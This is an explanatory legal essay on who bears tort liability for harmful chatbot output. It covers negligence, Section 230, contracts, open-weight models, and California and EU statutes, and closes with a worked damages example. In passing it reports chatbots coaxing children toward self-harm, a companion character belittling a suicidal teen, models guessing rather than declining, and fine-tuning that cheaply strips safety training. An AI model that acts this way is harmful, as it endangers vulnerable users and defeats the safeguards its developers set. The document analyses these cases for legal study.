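Colorado had cited malpractice suits as evidence that states have long policed bad advice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No First Amendment Exception for Professional-Client Speech* (2026) quotes the majority's answer that a malpractice claimant must prove that the professional breached a duty and that the breach caused an injury. Those demanding requirements may leave enough room for protected speech. Colorado could punish a counselor without proving any of this.

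The decision therefore favors suits after an injury over advance bans on what a professional may discuss. Pennsylvania's licensing law lets the state act without showing that anyone was injured, so Character Technologies could argue that the law resembles Colorado's. The state could reply, with good reason, that the majority accepted that licensing laws traditionally deal with qualifications, and that a false license number is a false statement of fact, not a point of view. The suit is safer if it concentrates on the characters' claims to be doctors rather than on everything they say about health.

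*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois and Nevada among them. These bans could be harder to defend if courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech. They don't obviously favor one viewpoint, but they may restrict conversations because of their subject. Writing for SCOTUSblog, the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky asked whether states can still effectively regulate any professional speech, even a therapist's advice to commit suicide. He read the majority as leaving harmful advice to malpractice law. Malpractice law is a poor substitute for regulation of chatbots, because a malpractice suit normally requires a professional who has accepted a patient.

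### Does the law need a new standard?

Dickinson argues that general rules, such as the duty to take reasonable care, can deal with AI, since legislators can't predict where the technology is going and the largest companies have the most influence over new statutes. Legislators have often reacted to inventions with detailed rules that aged badly. After the elevator arrived, for example, New York prohibited women from operating one before seven in the morning, while courts were already applying the ordinary duty of care.

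On this view, defamation law needs no change because it has never required a human author. A company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if it learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it despite a chance to correct it. Volokh reasons similarly.

Dickinson admits that opaque systems make fault harder to find, but sees several ways for courts to respond. They could leave the loss with a claimant who can't prove fault, infer carelessness, impose strict liability or adopt Diamantis's comparison. Each option has precedent or grows out of familiar doctrine, and Dickinson declines to choose among them.

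This supports letting judges develop the law case by case, but it leaves open which rule they should apply. The same bereaved family could win under strict liability and lose under negligence. Dickinson's examples of opaque systems are also mainly vehicles, where the duty to avoid physical injury is well established. The hardest chatbot cases involve words that lead to physical injury, and the existing rules for those cases conflict. *Winter* protects a publisher whose careless words lead to a reader's poisoning, while *Randi W.* allows a claim over careless words that expose a stranger to assault.

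### What would reasonable care cost?

Negligence and the risk-utility test both require a judgment about which precautions are worth taking. Learned Hand gave the best-known formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of injury without it, and L the size of the loss. Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. When a precaution only reduces the risk, its burden should be weighed against the losses it would prevent.

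Suppose a chatbot answers 20 million questions a year about combining medicines, and one answer in a million leads to a serious injury that costs $500,000. Without a precaution, that is 20 injuries and $10 million in losses a year. The company could check each answer against a medical database for $3 million a year, which would prevent 16 of the injuries and $8 million in losses. On these figures, the company would be negligent not to run the check.

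Wrongly blocked answers are a less visible cost of the check. Suppose it blocks 2% of answers by mistake, or 400,000 a year. If each was worth $5 to the user, the loss is $2 million and the full burden is $5 million, which is still less than the $8 million benefit. But if each was worth more than $12.50, the burden would exceed the benefit, and leaving out the check would be reasonable. The verdict could thus depend on the value of a blocked answer, which nobody knows how to measure. Some people would call a pharmacist instead, while others would take the medicines without asking anyone.

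Suppose a second check would cost another $4 million and prevent two of the four remaining injuries, saving $1 million. A negligence standard would not require the company to buy it. Under strict liability the company would still skip the check, because paying the two injured people $1 million is cheaper, but the company would bear the loss instead of them.

The formula suits chatbots in one respect, because it uses the risk across all users, so the company doesn't have to know which user will get the bad answer. But the formula also treats a death as a sum of money, and a jury that saw such a calculation might punish the company for making it.

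### How often leading models guess

Test results bear on which precautions are feasible. The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. The test's hallucination rate is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. In fall 2026, the rate ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models.

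This spread is good evidence that frequent guessing is avoidable in language models. A company whose model guesses on half of the questions it can't answer will struggle to convince a court that nobody could do better. Mark Walters lost in Georgia partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. A future claimant could confront the defendant's expert with a competitor's results.

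The figures don't show which model makes the fewest mistakes. Suppose one model can correctly answer 90 questions out of 100 and guesses on half of the other ten, giving five wrong answers. A second can correctly answer only 40 and guesses on a tenth of the other 60, giving six. The second has a much lower guessing rate but gives its users slightly more wrong answers.

The results also don't show how great a burden a company would bear to lower its model's rate. A model that declines more readily may also withhold answers it would have gotten right, and those lost answers are part of the burden in the Hand formula. Because the results describe models from late 2026, they can't establish what was feasible in 2023, when ChatGPT produced the false summary about Walters.

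The test also measures general knowledge, not how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user or whether it harms a private person's reputation. For a defamation suit, an expert could ask each company's model whether a few thousand ordinary people have criminal records, then count both the false accusations and the true answers each model withheld.

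## Who should bear the liability?

A chatbot's reply may be the work of a developer, a deployer and a user who wrote the character the model plays. Claimants tend to sue several parties at once. Megan Garcia, for example, sued a startup, its two founders and Google. Whatever standard of fault a court applies, it must also decide whose conduct to judge by that standard.

It makes sense to compare possible defendants by their control over the risk, their knowledge of it, and their ability to pay and to insure. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, which usually means someone with control and knowledge. A defendant's ability to pay affects prevention as well as compensation. Suppose a startup with $2 million in assets runs an app that has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million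 loss. A $500,000 precaution would remove an expected loss of $1 million, so it is worth buying. But the startup can't lose more than its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $200,000 and it will be tempted to skip the precaution. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Insurance could help if insurers refused to cover companies that had not tested their chatbots. But insurers prefer independent risks, like house fires in different cities, and a flaw in one popular model could injure people through hundreds of apps at once. In January 2026 the insurance data firm Verisk introduced standard clauses that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general business policies. California also prohibits insurers from covering a policyholder's willful wrongdoing.

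| Possible defendant | Control over the risk | Knowledge | Ability to pay and insure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and built-in safeguards, but not each app | Test results; may never see the conversations | Usually the greatest |
| Deployer | Audience, instructions, age checks and monitoring | Its own users and their complaints | Varies from an airline to a startup |
| Maker of a custom character | The character's description and opening line | What they asked for, but usually not the chats | Usually little |
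| Executive | Major decisions, such as when to release a model | Whatever warnings reached them | Personal wealth, often with company backing |
| Investor or supplier | Little, unless it helps to build the product | Varies | Often great |
| User who prompted the output | The prompts, and what happens to the reply | Their own purpose | Usually little |
| The AI system | It generates the reply | None that courts recognize | None, because it owns nothing |

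### Developers and deployers

Only the developer can retrain the model, and one improvement protects the users of every app built on it. But the developer may not know whether a customer is using the model to explain tax forms or to act as a teenager's companion. The deployer knows this and can check ages, watch for danger and write suitable instructions. A small deployer, though, can't examine how a model was trained and may have no realistic way to discover a rare failure.

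Product law usually lets the injured person sue every firm in the chain of supply. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), California's highest court extended strict liability to a car dealer, reasoning that the dealer might be the only firm the buyer could reach and could put pressure on the manufacturer. The firms can then divide the cost among themselves. Under a rule like this, a family would not have to work out which company's decision produced a chatbot's harmful statement.

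The maker of a sound component is generally not liable just because another firm used it in a dangerous product. The maker can be liable if the component was defective or if it took a substantial part in designing the finished product. To help trace the source of a chatbot's dangerous reply, an expert could rerun the conversation with and without the deployer's instructions. If the model produces the reply about as often without them, the fault probably lies in the model. If the reply appears only with them, the model's developer has a good defense, unless it should have made the model resist such instructions.

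### People who write characters or prompts

Some apps let users write a character's name, personality and opening line for other people to talk to. If someone tells a character to insist that it is a licensed therapist, it seems fair to hold them responsible for that dangerous feature, but less fair to hold them responsible for a reply they neither asked for nor expected. Character writers can't change the model and usually can't read other people's conversations, and some are children. The deployer can also block a dangerous description for everyone, whereas a lawsuit against its writer affects one character.

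A user who gets a chatbot to produce something that harms another person is a more obvious defendant. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI sued a user over sexual images of children made with its chatbot, Grok, while facing suits over such images itself. Even if the user is guilty, the company may also have been careless, since two parties can both cause an injury.

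Minnesota has decided that suing users over AI "nudification" is not enough. Its law, in force since August 1, 2026, allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation for platforms that let users undress people in images. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while xAI challenges it. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that the judge accepted that the state had chosen to restrict the tool because action against users comes only after the images have spread. The judge has not yet decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

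Such a rule is easier to make for images of this kind than for conversation. People have few good reasons to alter a photograph so that a stranger appears undressed, but the same answer about a poison could help a nurse treat a patient or help someone commit murder.

### Executives and backers

People who run a company are personally liable for torts they commit themselves, though not for the company's debts. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman installed outdoor lights after a burglary, her condominium association ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder then attacked her in her home. The California Supreme Court let her sue the individual directors because they had allegedly known of the danger and taken part in the decision.

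By this reasoning, a chief executive could be liable for the result of personally overruling a specific safety warning, but not merely for holding the job. According to the plaintiff's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, the judge in *Garcia* kept the founders in the case because they were personally involved in the product. The best reason for suing executives is that a company close to bankruptcy has little to lose, while its managers may have more. But personal liability also gives executives another reason to avoid hearing bad news.

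Investors and suppliers are harder to hold liable. Owning shares in a company does not make someone liable for its torts, and neither does renting it ordinary computing power. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack by letting supporters of the Islamic State use the same service as everyone else. Garcia's claim against Google survived at an early stage because she alleged that Google knowingly helped with a defective product, rather than just providing an ordinary service. If simply financing a chatbot company created liability, investors would watch safety more closely, but they would also prefer companies large enough to pay damages themselves, which would make it harder for small ones to compete.

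### Could the chatbot itself be liable?

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that the law treats AI systems as objects, not persons, wherever it has addressed the question. When an object causes harm, the law looks for a person connected to it, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of an animal. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny AI legal personhood. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of federal hacking law. It held that a person, not an AI agent, is the one who gains access to a computer, though Techdirt notes that it can be hard to tell which person.

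Some scholars see a "responsibility gap" when a system acts so unpredictably that nobody seems to deserve the blame. For that reason, the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Alexander and colleagues distinguish legal persons who have rights because of what they are, such as human beings, from those the law creates for practical purposes, such as companies. The Parliament's electronic persons would be closer to companies.

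Making a chatbot a legal person would not help an injured user unless someone also gave it money to pay damages. A company could give each chatbot $10,000, and everyone the chatbot harmed would have to share that sum. Legislators could require the chatbot to have more capital or insurance, but they could just as easily require the same of the company. The gap in responsibility is also smaller in law than in morality, because a court can make someone pay without blaming them. For example, the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for its bite even after taking every precaution.

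California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. The rule, enacted by AB 316 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused the harm. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, cites cases of chatbots coaxing children into self-harm as a reason for the law.

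The statute is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts points out. It creates no new claim, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company may not argue that its chatbot acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot's reply. The two arguments will often rest on the same evidence, so judges will have to decide which one a company is making.

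### Section 230, step by step

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, a person can sue a neighbor who defames them on Facebook but cannot sue Meta over the post. A company must meet three conditions to use this defense.

1. It must provide or use an "interactive computer service". A chatbot's website or app easily qualifies.
2. The claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of the information. A defamation claim does this, but a claim about a product's design may not. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash.
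3. The information must come from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one statement can have several providers.

Chatbot companies have trouble meeting the third condition. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people looking for housing to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to develop that content and so was not protected for it, but remained protected for what users wrote in an open comment box. A company whose software composes every word of a reply contributes far more to the content than Roommates.com did with its questionnaire.

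Most experts therefore expect that the law does not protect generated text. One told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to it. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, have also opposed extending it to chatbots, according to the Brown Political Review. Their view is some evidence of what the law was meant to do, but judges interpret the text Congress enacted in 1996, when nobody in Congress was thinking about language models. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that chatbots would not be protected, according to GZERO Media, but remarks made during argument are not binding.

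One argument against holding chatbot companies liable is that a chatbot only rearranges what other people wrote. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) gives it some support. A Google search result had placed Colin O'Kroley's name next to words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case on the same page. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only shortened and displayed someone else's text. But the Daily Journal argues that this "remix" argument should fail if the false claim did not exist before the chatbot generated it. Unlike the text in O'Kroley's search result, which all came from the page, an invented accusation has no other author to sue.

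In the other version, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers writing about advertising, argue that the user's input should be treated as the source of the content because a generative tool works the same way whether or not its user has a lawful purpose. This is convincing when a user pastes in a false accusation and asks for a translation, but much less so when a user asks a neutral question and the accusation first appears in the answer.

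A single rule on immunity for all chatbots would be a mistake. Henderson and colleagues argue that immunity depends on technical design, and consider separately systems that only quote, systems that retrieve documents before answering, and models trained on human feedback. A system that only quotes has the best claim to immunity. On an app with custom characters, immunity could cover a character description written by a user but not the replies the model generated from it.

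No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's side of a conversation. The closest rulings concern advertising tools. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (March 2026), a suit over fraudulent advertisements, a federal judge in California took the allegations as true and concluded that Section 230 would not protect Meta if its AI tools had "literally" generated the images and text, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts this with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), where the same court held that a platform kept its protection when it used AI to moderate users' posts. The two rulings are consistent because moderation removes other people's words without adding any.

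In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a dangerous challenge video to a child. If a company can count as a speaker when it recommends someone else's video, it should more easily count as one when its chatbot writes a new answer.

So far, chatbot companies have been reluctant to test whether Section 230 protects them. Bloomberg Government reported that, as of October 2025, none had invoked it in the suits over harm to teenagers. OpenAI didn't rely on it in Mark Walters's defamation suit either, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company saw no reason to risk a bad precedent when it could win under ordinary defamation law. The companies' two main defenses are also in tension. The more a company presents chatbot output as its own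 expression under the First Amendment, the harder it is to attribute that output to "another" provider, as Section 230 requires.

The Section 230 defense has also become less valuable. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that rejects it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will now have to fight long and expensive cases before an appeals court can end them. A chatbot company that loses on Section 230 in a federal court on the West Coast might have to hand over internal documents before it can appeal.

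Congress could settle whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so if it covered a chatbot's replies, it could defeat tort claims and some of the new rights to sue that California has created.

### How contracts shift the cost

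Companies also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped it at $100 or what the user paid over the past year, whichever is greater. A court may enforce such a cap against a customer who lost a morning's work, but is much less likely to do so after a serious injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a mother had signed a release before her disabled daughter drowned at a city summer camp. California's highest court held that a release of this kind generally can't excuse future gross negligence. Manufacturers can't use a contract to escape strict liability for a consumer's physical injury either.

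A user who accepts an arbitration clause agrees in advance to bring disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, often without the right to join a class action. Federal law requires judges to enforce most of these clauses. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper, but there is no jury and the evidence usually stays private. If most chatbot claims went to arbitration, the public might never learn which safety warnings a company had received.

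Families have several ways around an arbitration clause. In California, a minor can generally cancel a contract, and a claim for wrongful death belongs to the relatives, who usually haven't agreed to the company's terms. The clause can still delay a case. A Texas mother told a U.S. Senate committee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had tried to send her family's case to arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15.

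Companies use indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, to divide the cost of liability among themselves. For example, a developer might license its model only if the deployer agrees to pay for any claims arising from its app. That agreement doesn't bind the injured person, who can still sue both companies. An indemnity makes sense when the deployer controls the risk, but less so when a large developer can impose it on a startup that knows little about the model. It is also worth nothing if the startup goes bankrupt.

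### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained weights so that anyone can download and run it. Someone who does this at home is both deployer and user. There may be no account to suspend, no record of the conversation and no company monitoring it. If the model helps the user hurt somebody else, the victim can sue the user, who may have no money, or the developer, who may be abroad.

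The developer can argue that it lost control of the model when it published it. Users can also remove the safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of further training to undo much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not even an open model. A victim could use the same evidence to argue that the developer should have expected users to remove the safeguards. Unlike a company that runs its own chatbot, the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous version after people have copied it.

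Making developers pay for everything people do with their open models would probably end most open releases. Outside researchers would lose models they can examine closely, and users would lose a way to keep their conversations private. It seems fairer to judge developers on their decision to publish. A court could ask what tests the developer ran first and whether those tests covered versions with the safeguards removed. A business that puts an open model into a commercial app can bear a deployer's usual responsibilities, because it chose the model and controls the app.

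### The new statutes compared

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) places its duties on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that this includes businesses that offer a chatbot they didn't develop. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so an airline's help-desk bot is exempt. A general assistant might be covered if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time.

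Under the statute, an operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. Injured people who sue can recover their lawyers' fees as well as damages, whereas Americans normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. But they must still prove that the violation caused the injury, which is the hardest question in the suicide cases.

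California strengthened these rules in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law requires operators to determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor. It also limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. Families can sue only over violations concerning crisis referrals, notice to parents, default protections and harmful outputs, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office. Public prosecutors can also enforce the law.

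The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make the developer the main defendant. It would treat AI systems as products, which would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, at least for claims under the act. It would also create a federal claim for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults. As introduced, the bill would hold deployers liable like developers if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

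| Law | Who is exposed | What it changes for claimants | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots | A right to sue for damages and lawyers' fees | In force since January 2026; annual reports begin in July 2027 |
| SB 1119 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots | A child or parent can sue over certain violations | Signed on September 10, 2026; takes effect in 2027 at the earliest |
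| AB 316 (California) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Defendants can't argue that the AI acted autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Developers, and some deployers | A federal product liability claim | Introduced in 2025; apparently not passed |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Manufacturers, component makers and importers, among others | No need to prove fault, and easier access to evidence | Covers products marketed from December 9, 2026 |

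By contrast, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override these laws. The Justice Department also backed xAI against Minnesota's nudification law.

In March 2026 the White House also published a framework for federal legislation. It recommends barring states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. A rule like that could help OpenAI in the suits over the Florida State University shooting, depending on whether "penalize" covers ordinary damages. It would help much less in Adam Raine's case, where no third party committed a crime. Congress does not appear to have enacted a general override of state AI laws.

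### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Member states must write these rules into their own law.

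Disclosure orders and legal presumptions could make chatbot cases easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

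The directive covers only death, injury, harm to property and loss of data. Injury now includes medically recognized damage to psychological health, which would cover a diagnosed depressive illness but not ordinary distress. This is close to the English requirement of a recognized psychiatric illness. The directive does not cover lost reputation, so someone like Robby Starbuck could not use it to claim for that harm.

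It's still uncertain whether the directive covers a chatbot's bad advice. Under its preamble, software is a product but information, such as the content of an e-book, is not. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the printed paper. A chatbot company will rely on that ruling, but the comparison is imperfect because a newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote, while the purpose of a chatbot's software is to produce the advice itself.

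The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product. A chatbot on the market before December 9 generally remains under the old rules, unless an update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

### One harmful conversation under two systems

Suppose a large developer licenses its model to a startup, which runs a companion app. An adult user creates a character and instructs it never to step out of its role. A 15-year-old girl, whose age the startup knows, tells this character that she is thinking of hurting herself. The character belittles her, and the app does not refer her to a crisis service. She injures herself and survives, and a psychiatrist diagnoses a lasting illness.

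She sues all three in California for negligence and also sues the two companies for product liability. Her claim against the startup is the strongest, because it knew her age, ran the app and broke its duty under SB 243 to provide a crisis referral. The developer is not an operator under that law, so she must show that it was careless or that its model was defective. The character's creator may argue that they never expected a child in distress to use the character. Under AB 316, none of the three can argue that the AI acted autonomously. Section 230 may protect the startup from liability for the creator's written description, but probably not for the replies or the missing referral.

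A jury might award her $200,000 for medical costs and $800,000 for suffering, and assign 20% of the fault to the developer, 60% to the startup and 20% to the creator. In California, each careless defendant may have to pay all of the economic loss, here the medical costs, but only its own share of the damages for suffering. For suffering, the developer would owe $160,000, the startup $480,000 and the creator $160,000. If the creator has no money, the girl could still collect $840,000 from the two companies, made up of $200,000 for medical costs and $640,000 for suffering.

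If the startup is also bankrupt, only the developer can pay. It owes $360,000, made up of all $200,000 in medical costs and its own $160,000 share. But if the court treats the app as a defective product and holds both companies strictly liable, California law makes companies in the same supply chain liable for each other's shares, and the developer would owe $840,000. She could therefore recover $480,000 more if the chatbot counts as a product, though the jury's view of who was to blame is the same. Even if the startup had agreed to indemnify the developer, it couldn't pay.

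Now suppose she lives in Germany and the app came onto the market after the new rules began to apply. The startup is the manufacturer of the app, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the app defective, each company is liable for the full amount. The developer can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the startup's design or instructions. If both companies are outside the EU, she can claim against an importer or a representative they have appointed in the EU.

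The creator would probably not be liable under the directive, which is aimed at businesses. But the creator's contribution does not reduce what the companies owe her, because a third party's act is no defense when the product was also defective. On the same figures, she could recover the full $1 million from the developer alone. She would probably receive much less than in California, because German courts award far smaller sums for suffering than American juries do. Neither company's terms of use could limit what it owes her, since the directive does not allow a contract to restrict this liability.
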